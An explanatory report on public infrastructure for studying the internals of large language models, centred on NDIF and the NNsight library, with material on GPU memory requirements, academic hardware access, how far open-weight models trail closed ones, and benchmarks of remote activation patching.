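# Public research infrastructure for studying the internals of large AI models

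## What it takes to study the inside of a large model, and who can do it

Large AI models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations with billions of constants set by training. Nobody wrote the rules such a model uses to choose its words, so a researcher who wants to know how it reached an answer has to study the arithmetic itself. Research of this kind is called interpretability. Auditors are also interested in a model's internals, because they can see from a test what the model did in that test but not why.

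The companies that train the most capable models can study their internals whenever they want. Most outsiders cannot, and several governments now pay for equipment meant to help them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models running on shared machines and lets researchers experiment on them over the internet. The NSF also leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which grants computing time. The European Union has its AI Factories, built around public supercomputers, and Britain has its AI Research Resource. Nearly all of this effort goes to models that anyone can download, which do not include the most capable ones. Much of its value therefore depends on whether findings about downloadable models also hold for models that cannot be downloaded.

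### Weights, activations and gradients

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced NDIF, includes a small example in which Llama 3.1 8B, a model Meta published in 2024, completes the sentence "The Louvre is located in the city of". A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In this example, the most probable next token is "Paris".

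The model's weights are the numbers that training produced, about eight billion in this case. They stay the same whatever sentence the model is given. If anything in the model amounts to knowing where the Louvre is, it is in these weights, but it isn't labeled and probably isn't stored in one place.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for a particular input. Llama 3.1 8B passes its input through 32 successive stages, called layers, and after each layer every token has a list of 4,096 activations. Changing "Louvre" to "Colosseum" in the input changes the activations from that word onward but doesn't change the weights.

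A gradient measures how sensitive one number is to a small change in another. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the model's score for "Paris" by 0.02, the gradient of the score with respect to that activation is 2. The same calculation works for weights, and training consists largely of computing such gradients and adjusting the weights accordingly. Researchers also use gradients to find out which of the model's many numbers mattered for an answer. Weights, activations and gradients together make up a model's internals.

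### Reading, changing and attributing

Suppose a researcher suspects that the model has encoded by its sixth layer that the Louvre is French. She can run it on several hundred sentences about French and Italian landmarks, save the 4,096 activations from that layer at the last token of each landmark's name, and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. A probe is often just a weighted sum with a threshold. If it also correctly sorts landmarks that weren't in the fitting data, the activations contain the information in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. The model may still not use that information, since a probe can pick up a pattern that plays no part in the answer.

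To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to change something. A deliberate change to the activations during a run is called an intervention, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate a common one, activation patching. They run the Louvre sentence alongside "The Colosseum is located in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". After the sixth layer, they copy the activations at the last token of "Colosseum" over those at the last token of "Louvre". The remaining 26 layers then run as usual, and the model completes the unchanged Louvre sentence with "Rome". Copying those 4,096 numbers was enough to switch the city, which is causal evidence that a probe can't provide.

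One patch tests one place. The sentence has about ten tokens and the model has 32 layers, so a full map of where the city comes from takes more than 300 patched runs, and far more for a long document or for single neurons. Attribution offers a shortcut. Let *s* be the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris" on the Louvre sentence. Write *l* for an activation in the Louvre run, *c* for the matching activation in the Colosseum run, and *g* for the gradient of *s* with respect to *l*. The effect of patching a given place is then roughly

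change in *s* ≈ the sum, over the activations at that place, of *g* × (*c* − *l*).

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that yields gradients, give every *g*, *c* and *l*, so the effects of all 300 patches can be estimated with little computation. The formula treats the model's response as a straight line, so the score can mislead where the response curves. It therefore makes sense to use attribution to draw up a shortlist of places and then run the actual patches on those.

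### Who holds the weights, and who may look

All of these methods require white-box access, which is permission to read a model's internals and usually to change them as well. Black-box access, such as through a chat window, only allows someone to send inputs and read outputs. A researcher with black-box access can ask about the Louvre in fifty different phrasings and learn a good deal about how the model behaves, but she can't read or overwrite the activations at the sixth layer.

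The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders normally get only black-box access. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 report from an NSF workshop, lists paid interfaces to models such as GPT-4 among the resources academics use, but says that the research these interfaces can support is limited because academics don't have the models themselves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with a large enough computer, have white-box access without asking the developer. The developer of a closed model can also choose to give a particular outsider white-box access.

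Open weights still leave much about a model's training hidden. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. With those, a researcher could investigate which documents taught the model where the Louvre is, and when in training it first answered "Paris". Few developers release all of this. In Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), an analysis of sixteen notable open releases found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for, though a Swiss public consortium did publish the weights, data and training code of its national model.

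### How much memory a model takes

A downloaded model is a very large file. To run it at a useful speed, the researcher has to fit the weights into the memory of one or more GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The size follows from one multiplication:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter.

Developers commonly store each parameter, or weight, in 16 bits (two bytes). Engineers can also round the weights to 4 bits (half a byte), which is called quantization. The table applies the formula and divides the result by 80 gigabytes, the memory of the Nvidia A100 and H100 data-centre chips common in university clusters.

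| Parameters | Example | Memory at 16 bits | 80 GB GPUs | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 1 | 4 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 2 | 35 GB | 1 |
| 405 billion | Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 11 | 203 GB | 3 |
| 1 trillion | Kimi K2.6 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |
| 2.8 trillion | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5,600 GB | 70 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

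The leading open-weight models now fall in the bottom rows. The November 2026 edition of *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ("Comparison of open-weight models"), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first. Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the next three models have between 552 and 774 billion. All four are mixtures of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, about 104 billion parameters in Kimi's case. This reduces computation much more than memory use, because the next token may need a different part of the network, so all 2.8 trillion parameters normally have to be kept in memory.

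The GPU counts are minimums, for three reasons:

- **Activations take room too.** Saving the output of every layer of Llama 3.1 8B costs about a quarter of a megabyte per token, so a probing study that kept everything for a million tokens would fill some 260 gigabytes, sixteen times the size of the model. Researchers get around this by saving only the layers and positions they need.
- **Gradients with respect to the weights double the bill**, since there is one gradient for each weight.
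- **The 4-bit columns come with a scientific cost.** Rounding the weights shifts the activations, so a person who studies the rounded copy is studying a slightly different model. The objection falls away for models that developers release in 4-bit form to begin with, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.6.

Newer chips hold more than 80 gigabytes each, which lowers the number of chips and leaves the number of gigabytes where it was.

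### What university researchers have

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the hardware they could use for a single project (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-off respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for renting from a cloud company. Owning is also cheaper than renting. By the group's figures, a machine with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

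What four GPUs can do depends on the type of GPU. Respondents most often named the RTX 3090 (a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory), the A6000 (48 gigabytes) and the A100 (80 gigabytes).

- Four RTX 3090s hold 96 gigabytes. That takes an 8-billion-parameter model at full 16-bit precision, or a 70-billion one at 4 bits.
- Four A6000s hold 192 gigabytes, enough for the 70-billion model at 16 bits.
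- Four A100s hold 320 gigabytes and could just take the 405-billion model at 4 bits, with a little over 100 gigabytes left for everything else.

A trillion-parameter model doesn't fit on any of these sets, even at 4 bits. At that precision, it would fit on a full machine of eight A100s, which the respondents with the best access could use for a few days. Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits would need nine such machines, which would cost up to $1.8 million at the 2024 price.

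The nine machines also have to run a single job together, and 41% of the survey's respondents had no support for this in their cluster. Some universities owned several machines but had no fast connection between them, which one respondent called "a bummer" for fitting anything above 7 billion parameters. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower. One American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. More than half of the respondents (57%) used their GPUs for model analysis, so the shortage affects people who study internals.

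Fifty people recruited by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, about 60% of them PhD students, are a thin basis for conclusions about universities in general, and the figures are two and a half years old. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relies on them for academic access to GPUs, but its other evidence suggests that averages hide large differences between universities. At top-tier research universities, median spending on computing research in the 2024 fiscal year was $6.1 million in states that receive little federal research money and $14.9 million in other states. In the most recent year of another survey it cites, spending at the 90th percentile of US computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter barely changed. I would not apply this guess to any single campus, but researchers who had four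 GPUs in 2024 are probably better equipped now at rich universities and not much better equipped at poor ones.

### Which models researchers study

To see whether these limits show in the research itself, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. They drew the papers from the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of the field by Javier Ferrando and colleagues. They excluded surveys, tutorials, papers without experiments on models, papers that used only closed or custom-built models or designs other than the transformer (the standard architecture of language models), and anything from before 2019.

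They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. They took scores from two public leaderboards and averaged them when a model appeared on both. Their main result is that 60.6% of papers from February 2023 onward still studied models that score below 40%, not far above guessing, even though much stronger open-weight models were available in that period. Few papers studied models that score 70% or more.

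The group also found that in 2019 and 2020 the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in research papers, and in 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. They describe this as a growing disparity, which is fair for the endpoints, but the yearly ratio varied between 4.8 and 67.7 in the intervening years, so it is hard to call the trend steady.

The 60.6% figure depends on how the group selected papers and scored models. The papers all come from the reference list of a single review, and reviews are biased towards work that has had time to become well known. Some older models, mostly relatives of Google's BERT, had no MMLU score, so the group gave them the score of the model nearest in size. This is crude, but those models are small and would have scored near the bottom anyway. The group also counted only the largest model in each paper, which works against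 the finding because it makes the field look more ambitious than it was.

The group suggests that engineering and infrastructure barriers, which it was building a service to remove, may be part of the reason researchers study small models. There are other reasons to pick one. A researcher who wants to trace a computation from end to end has a better chance with GPT-2 than with a model a thousand times larger, and can compare the results with years of earlier work on GPT-2. Papers also take months to write, so work on some 2023 papers began before the stronger models existed. The survey doesn't show how many researchers were unable to use large models and how many didn't want to.

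The count also ends in 2024, and small models have since improved so much that the threshold has lost most of its meaning. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the Louvre example, scores well above 40% and fits on one gaming card. According to a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on consumer hardware reach the level of the world's best models within a year or less. A researcher with modest equipment can now study abilities that no model had when most of the 184 papers came out.

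Small open-weight models still score far below the best ones, however. In Artificial Analysis' November comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46. The Alibaba model needs 54 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits on a single A100, while Kimi needs seventy A100s.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Even a researcher with unlimited hardware would be working some months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay on 3 December 2026. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests, then looked back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored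 323 and trailed by 177 days. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The figure depends on when it is measured. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it will keep growing until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. At launch, several flagship releases since 2024 had lags of about two to six months, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These lags show no clear trend.

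Other measurements give similar results. The research group Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which implies a lag of six months.

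Cyberattack skills matter a good deal to auditors. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.2's successor with earlier closed models and found it six to seven months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. A reasonable summary is therefore three to seven months, depending on the skill and on who measures it.

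All of these comparisons use closed models that outsiders can at least query or test. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true delay longer. A lag in test scores also describes only behaviour. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a separate model from Claude Fable 5.2, trained by a different company on different data, and two models with equal scores could arrive at "Paris" through different internal steps.

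### Hardware, software and permission

A university group that wanted to repeat the Louvre experiment on Kimi K3.1 Pro would first lack the hardware, for the reasons in the table. If it got the hardware, it would then lack suitable software. On one chip, the patch takes a few lines of code. When a model is split over dozens of chips, the numbers to be copied may be split across several of them, and the experiment has to work with the system that coordinates the chips. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the popular programs for serving large models to many users at once. These programs could already split a model across chips, but they offered only black-box access.

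The same group could not study the internals of Claude Fable 5.2, even with enough chips and programmers, because it does not have permission to access the weights. Governments can buy chips and pay programmers, and the public programmes do both to varying degrees. But researchers can access a closed model's weights only if the company that holds them agrees or is legally required to give access.

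## How NDIF lets many researchers experiment on one running model

NDIF addresses both the hardware and software problems by letting researchers send their experiments to a server that already has the model in memory. A researcher writes the experiment on a laptop using NNsight, a free Python library that extends PyTorch, the toolkit in which most researchers write neural networks. The server runs the model with her changes and returns the numbers she asked for. NDIF can only load weights that somebody has released, so the problem of permission remains.

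### Three neurons in layer 16

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the system with a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the model from the Louvre example. The model normally continues "The truth is the" with "truth", but setting three of its neurons to 10 changes the continuation to "lie".

The neurons belong to a part of each layer that expands a token's 4,096 activations into 14,336 intermediate numbers and then combines those into 4,096 again. Each intermediate number is one neuron. The experiment changes numbers 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16, and only at the last token of the prompt. (Programmers count from zero, so layer 16 is the seventeenth of the 32.) In NNsight, the core of it takes three lines:

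```python
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The first line supplies the prompt and specifies that the model should run on NDIF. In the second line, `mlp` is shorthand, defined earlier in the script, for the step in layer 16 that combines the neurons, and `-1` means the last token. The third line marks the model's output to be saved.

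The same intervention in plain PyTorch takes six lines of code. The researcher writes a function, attaches it to the layer as a "hook" that PyTorch calls whenever the model reaches that layer, runs the model and removes the hook. The three extra lines are a small burden, but the PyTorch version also needs the model's 16 gigabytes of weights on the machine where it runs.

NNsight builds a skeleton of the model on the researcher's laptop, with the name and shape of every part but placeholders instead of weights. She can write an experiment with this skeleton because Python can look up layer 16 and find that it has 14,336 neurons. The skeleton can't compute anything, so when Python reaches the indented lines, NNsight holds them back until a real model is running, a technique known as deferred execution. If she leaves out `remote=True`, NNsight loads the weights on her own machine and runs the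 same lines there. She can therefore debug an experiment on a small local model and then try it on a large remote one.

Deferral makes mistakes surface late. NNsight can partly remedy this by first testing the block on "fake" arrays that have a shape but no contents. An attempt to set neuron 20,000 then fails on the laptop within moments, rather than after a wait in the server's queue.

The group describes the three neurons in the "lie" example as ones that make the model invert the meaning of its output, but a single prompt can't show that. Testing the idea would take many short runs of one model. A researcher would try hundreds of prompts, and would also set random trios of neurons to 10 to see how often any large disturbance flips a word.

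### The experiment as a graph

In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, NNsight converts the three lines into a data structure called the intervention graph. It builds on the computation graph, a standard way to describe a neural network's arithmetic.

A computation graph has two kinds of node. A variable node stands for a value, such as the activations after layer 5. An apply node stands for an operation, which takes in one or more values and produces one. Arrows run from values to the operations that use them, and from operations to the values they produce. With *V* for the variable nodes, *A* for the apply nodes and *E* for the arrows, the graph is

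*C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*), where *E* ⊆ (*V* × *A*) ∪ (*A* × *V*).

The graph must also be acyclic, meaning that following the arrows from a node never leads back to it. This guarantees that the computer can always find an operation whose inputs are ready.

An intervention is a second, much smaller graph *C*′ = (*V*′, *A*′, *E*′), plus two sets of arrows that connect it to the model's graph:

- Getters run from a value in the model to an operation in the intervention (*G* ⊆ *V* × *A*′).
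- Setters run from a value in the intervention back to an operation in the model (*S* ⊆ *V*′ × *A*).

In the "lie" experiment, a getter passes the 14,336 neuron values of layer 16 to an operation that overwrites three of them. A setter passes the altered list to the step that combines the neurons, replacing the original list. Another getter passes the model's final output to the operation that saves it. The intervention graph is the union of all such edits, and the group calls joining it to the model "interleaving."

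Some combinations of getters and setters are impossible to run. A toy model might add 1 to its input to get *u*, double *u* to get *v*, and subtract 3 from *v* to get its output. For an input of 4, *u* is 5, *v* is 10 and the output is 7.

Suppose a researcher reads *u*, multiplies it by 10 and feeds the result into the subtraction in place of *v*. The computer adds 1, multiplies by 10, subtracts 3 and gets 47. Now suppose she reads *v*, adds 1 and feeds the result into the doubling in place of *u*. The combined graph now has a cycle, so neither step can run first. The doubling needs *v* + 1, and *v* doesn't exist until the doubling has finished. The computer executes steps rather than solving equations, so it can't use the solution to *v* = 2(*v* + 1), which is −2 and doesn't depend on the input of 4.

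For every getter (*v*, *a*′) and setter (*v*′, *a*) in an edit, the formal rule allows no path from *a* to *v* through the model and none from *v*′ to *a*′ through the intervention. In a language model, a researcher can therefore copy activations from layer 5 into layer 20 of the same run, but not from layer 20 into layer 5. To do the latter, she has to run the model twice, saving layer 20 in the first run and writing it into layer 5 in the second. This creates no cycle, because layer 20 of the first run doesn't depend on the second run.

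Because the graph is data, NNsight can save it as a text file in JSON format. A researcher can archive the file with her paper, and another laboratory can rerun it without rebuilding her software. The format supports 217 basic PyTorch operations and gradients, so it can express both patches and the attribution method from the previous section.

### To the server and back

A researcher first registers for a free key through NDIF's *Get Started* page. When her script reaches the end of the indented block, NNsight packages the experiment and sends it with the key to NDIF's web server, which queues the request for the model she named. Her screen shows the job's status as it changes from "queued" to "running" to "completed", as NDIF's *Releases* (2026) describes. She can also disconnect after submitting the job and collect the result later.

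A small model runs on one GPU, where the server can apply the experiment directly. Llama 3.1 405B is split across many GPUs, so one GPU process, the head, passes the complete experiment to all the others, and they start together. When the experiment needs an activation list that is split across several GPUs, the server gathers the pieces, applies the change to the whole list and divides it up again. The researcher's three lines of code stay the same, apart from the layer and neuron numbers.

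When the run ends, the head process stores the results and notifies the laptop, which downloads them and fills in the variable `out`. The laptop receives only values marked with `save`. In the "lie" experiment, `out` contains a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary at every position of the prompt, a little over a megabyte in total. The laptop then picks the highest score at the last position. If the researcher had put that step inside the block, the server would have sent her one number. The weights stay on the server, which deletes unsaved activations once no later step needs them.

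This division leads to a mistake that the NNsight guide warns about. If a researcher creates an empty list on her laptop and fills it inside a remote block, the laptop's list stays empty because the server fills a copy. She has to create the list inside the block and save it.

Researchers can also bundle several runs into one request, which NNsight calls a session. An example in the guide patches activations from "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" into "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of". The server first runs the Rapinoe sentence and captures the activations after the sixth layer at the last token. It then runs the O'Neal sentence twice, once unchanged for comparison and once with the captured activations written in. The researcher waits in the queue once and receives two words, the ordinary completion and the patched one, while the captured activations stay on the server.

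Researchers can also run training on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include a sample script that fits a linear map, the basic component of most probes, to activations from Llama 3.1 405B. Training the map on a laptop would require downloading the activations for every training example.

### Sharing one copy of the model

NDIF saves hardware through co-tenancy, which means that several users' experiments run on one shared copy of a model without interfering with each other. If ten researchers each loaded their own 16-bit copy of Llama 3.1 405B, they would need at least 110 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and most would sit idle while the researchers wrote code or read results. With NDIF, all ten can share a single copy running on eleven of these GPUs.

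Researchers can share a running model safely only if no user's experiment can damage it for the others. If someone set a layer's weights to zero and the change persisted, every later experiment would produce invalid results, and the other users might not notice. In the published design, experiments have no direct access to the weights, and the server rejects any graph containing an operation that is not on its permitted list.

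Researchers do sometimes want to change weights, for example to erase a fact or to fine-tune a model. NDIF lets them simulate the change. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, and a step with weight matrix *W* turns an incoming list of activations *x* into *Wx*. If the researcher wanted to add Δ to the weights, the step would produce

(*W* + Δ)*x* = *Wx* + Δ*x*.

She can get the same result by leaving *W* alone and adding Δ*x* to the step's output. Both *x* and *Wx* are activations, which she is allowed to read and change. For instance, to add 0.5 to the weight connecting neuron 394 to the seventh output, she adds half of neuron 394's value to that output. The change affects only her run.

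For the step in layer 16, Δ could have as many entries as *W*, almost 59 million. A popular fine-tuning method called LoRA avoids this by writing Δ as the product of two thin matrices. With an inner dimension of four, these would have about 74,000 entries in total. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues provide a script that trains such a pair for the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B to make the model answer "Paris" to a blank prompt. The server creates and trains the two matrices, then sends them to the researcher, who can reattach them to the model in later requests.

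In the system the group tested, the server ran users' requests one at a time, without reloading the model's weights between them. The group simulated between 1 and 100 users who all sent short prompts to Llama 3.1 8B on a single 48-gigabyte GPU and saved the output of a random layer. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. The group planned to merge several users' prompts into one batch, so that the model would run once for all of them and each experiment would access only its own rows. NNsight already batches several prompts from a single user this way.

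### From graphs to Python code

NNsight has changed a good deal since the paper, though a researcher from 2024 would recognize most of the commands. Its package page lists version 0.8.4, from November 2026. According to the guide, NNsight no longer records the operations in the indented block as a graph. Instead, it extracts the block's text, compiles it and runs it as ordinary Python in a separate thread, alongside the model. When the thread reaches a line that reads layer 16, it pauses until the model reaches that layer, takes the actual numbers and changes them, and the model continues.

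This lets a script use an ordinary `if` statement on real activations, for example to set the three neurons to 10 only when they are below some threshold. `print` shows values as the run proceeds (on NDIF, the printed text comes back as a log message).

Researchers lose some freedom over the order of their code. A script that reads layer 5 and then layer 2 fails, because layer 2 has already finished by the time the script tries to read it. The graph version could have run this experiment, which has no cycle, by sorting the operations before the start. Putting the second read in a separate block within the same batch fixes the problem. Impossible experiments fail for the same reason. A script can't copy layer 20 into layer 5 of the same run, because layer 5 has already finished by the time the script can read layer 20.

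In version 0.5.16 (January 2026), NNsight began sending users' functions to NDIF as source code instead of bytecode, Python's compiled form (Fiotto-Kaufman, 2026). Bytecode differs between versions of Python, so the change lets a laptop running Python 3.10 use a server running 3.11.

Co-tenancy is harder to make safe when users send Python programs instead of graphs. The 2024 server received a graph built from a fixed set of operations and could check each one against its list. A Python program can open files, start other programs and reach forbidden functions indirectly. The server could scan the source for anything outside a permitted list, run each experiment in a process with very few privileges, or do both. NDIF's *National Deep Inference Fabric* (2023), the README of the server software, explains how to install and test the server but not how it separates one user's code from another's.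 The software is open source, so a university that wants to run its own copy can inspect the safeguards before giving outside users access. The paper's safety argument is about graphs and may not apply to source code.

NDIF's *nnsight* library has protections against accidents. According to its README, the `edit` command creates an altered version of a model and leaves the original unchanged. This helps a careful user who makes a mistake, but it wouldn't stop a hostile user.

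The January change also let researchers run part of an experiment on their own machines. The server can pause while a chosen function runs locally, then continue with the values the researcher uploads. This could suit code that NDIF won't run or that depends on private data, but it requires sending activations over the internet.

At least one popular program for serving large models is no longer limited to black-box access. In December 2025, NDIF released a rebuilt connection between NNsight and vLLM, one of the best known of these programs, and researchers can now intervene on models that vLLM has split across several GPUs.

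### Supercomputers, Petals and Garçon

The usual alternative to NDIF is time on a supercomputer. The researcher gets one or more machines to herself, loads the weights, sets the model up to run across the GPUs and adds her experiment. She can run any code she likes because there are no other users it could harm. But the model sits idle while she is thinking, and every other group has to repeat the same engineering work.

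Petals, an open-source system from 2023, pools volunteers' hardware. Each volunteer hosts a few layers of a model, and activations pass from one machine to the next. To intervene after layer 6, a researcher has Petals send her the activations at that point, changes them on her own computer and sends them back. Her code never runs on anyone else's machine, so Petals doesn't have NDIF's isolation problem, but it has to transfer more data. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, the activations after one layer of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 5 megabytes, and they have to travel both ways for every intervention. NDIF applies the patch on the server and can return just 32 numbers.

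The system most similar to NDIF is Garçon, an internal tool that Anthropic described in 2021. It also lets researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Garçon lets users attach arbitrary code to the model, which makes sharing one copy unsafe, so each user has to start a separate one. Running separate copies is more practical for a company with plenty of GPUs than for a public service.

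| System | Where the model runs | Where the researcher's code runs | Model copies for ten users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supercomputer allocation | Machines reserved for one user | The same machines | Ten |
| Petals | Volunteers' machines, a few layers on each | Her own computer | Shared |
| Garçon | Anthropic's cluster | The same cluster | Ten |
| NDIF | A shared server | The same server | One |

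The objection to Garçon also applies, at least in part, to NDIF now that NNsight sends Python source. Like Garçon, NDIF runs code that its users wrote, so they can share a model safely only if the server restricts that code tightly enough.

### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first checked that NNsight itself doesn't slow experiments down. They compared it with three other libraries for studying model internals, baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens, on a machine with four Nvidia H100 GPUs and without NDIF. They used each library to patch activations in GPT-2 XL, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, all four took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds per batch. TransformerLens took about three times as long to load models, probably because it converts their weights to a standard format, and was also slower at patching GPT-2 XL. The other differences were small, and the group advises researchers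 with their own machines to choose a library on other grounds, such as its features.

The main benchmark compares an exclusive allocation with NDIF on the same type of hardware. The group used OPT, a family of models that Meta released in 2022, in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran activation patching on one batch of 32 sentences about who gave something to whom, like "After Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", where the right answer is "Ann". They repeated each measurement 128 times, and the table gives some of the averages in seconds. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the number of batches at which a researcher who loads the model once on her own machine finishes sooner than one who uses NDIF.

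| OPT model | Own machine: load | Own machine: patch one batch | NDIF: set up | NDIF: patch one batch | Own machine ahead from batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 5 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 13 billion | 5.97 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 17 |
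| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 29 |
| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 28 |

Loading time on the researcher's own machine grows almost in proportion to model size. NDIF already has the model loaded, so its set-up time hardly changes. Patching is slower on NDIF at every size because the request and the results must cross a network. The group calls this overhead roughly constant. It is 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for models of up to 30 billion parameters, but 0.85 seconds at 66 billion.

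The group concludes that NDIF saves time for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, but the threshold depends on what is counted. For a job that loads the model once and runs one batch, NDIF is already faster at 1.3 billion parameters. If only patching time is counted, it is never faster. Long jobs therefore run faster on a researcher's own machine at any model size. Three hundred batches on the 66-billion-parameter model, about the number of patches in a full map of the Louvre sentence, would take ten minutes on the researcher's machine and fourteen on NDIF. Few researchers would find that difference enough reason to buy or book several GPUs. Grouping runs in a session could also narrow the gap, because they would share one trip across the network.

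The newer design probably hasn't made much difference. According to the NNsight guide, starting a block has a fixed overhead of about 0.3 milliseconds, which is negligible next to half a second of network traffic.

The group compared NDIF with Petals by installing private copies of both on a server with one RTX A6000 GPU and connecting to it at about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching, as expected given how much data Petals has to move. Using a single server favored Petals, whose activations would normally travel between volunteers' machines over the internet.

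None of these timings include waiting. A supercomputer user may queue for hours for machines, and an NDIF user may have to wait behind other people's requests, as in the test with 100 simulated users. The largest model in the group's timings is Llama 3.1 70B, which took 44 seconds to load on the researcher's own machine and 0.7 seconds to set up on NDIF. The group published no timings for Llama 3.1 405B.

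## NDIF and its European pilot in operation

In 2024, NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University in Boston to build NDIF as a service for researchers across the United States. David Bau, a computer scientist at the university, directs the project. The money comes in installments. The award runs from May 2024 to April 2028, and NSF had committed $6.19 million by August 2025, according to the entry *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* in HigherGov, a commercial database of government grants.

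Northeastern develops the software, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign provides the machines. NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI* describes the original plan, which was to use DeltaAI, a system NCSA was about to launch. NDIF's *The Fabric* now names Delta, an older NCSA supercomputer, instead. According to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*, the NSF had meanwhile given NCSA another $4.9 million for Delta, partly for machines that can run models needing more than a terabyte of GPU memory. NDIF's largest machine fits that description.

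### Which models fit on NDIF's machines

In June 2026, NDIF was using seven of Delta's machines, or nodes. One has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The other six each have four Nvidia A40 chips with 48 gigabytes each, or 192 gigabytes per node. NCSA's *Delta* lists eight such H200 nodes and a hundred such A40 nodes on the supercomputer, so NDIF had an eighth of those H200s and 6% of those A40s.

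At the time, NDIF's home page featured four models. It labeled Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 "warm". DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that works through problems step by step before answering. The table applies the memory formula from the first section to these four models and to two larger models that NDIF did not feature.

| Model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Smallest set of Delta nodes that holds it |
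| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 16 GB | One chip of an A40 node |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 140 GB | One A40 node |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | One H200 node |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 671 GB | One H200 node |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 500 GB | One H200 node |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 2,000 GB | Two H200 nodes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 | 1,400 GB | Two H200 nodes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 | 5,600 GB | Five H200 nodes |

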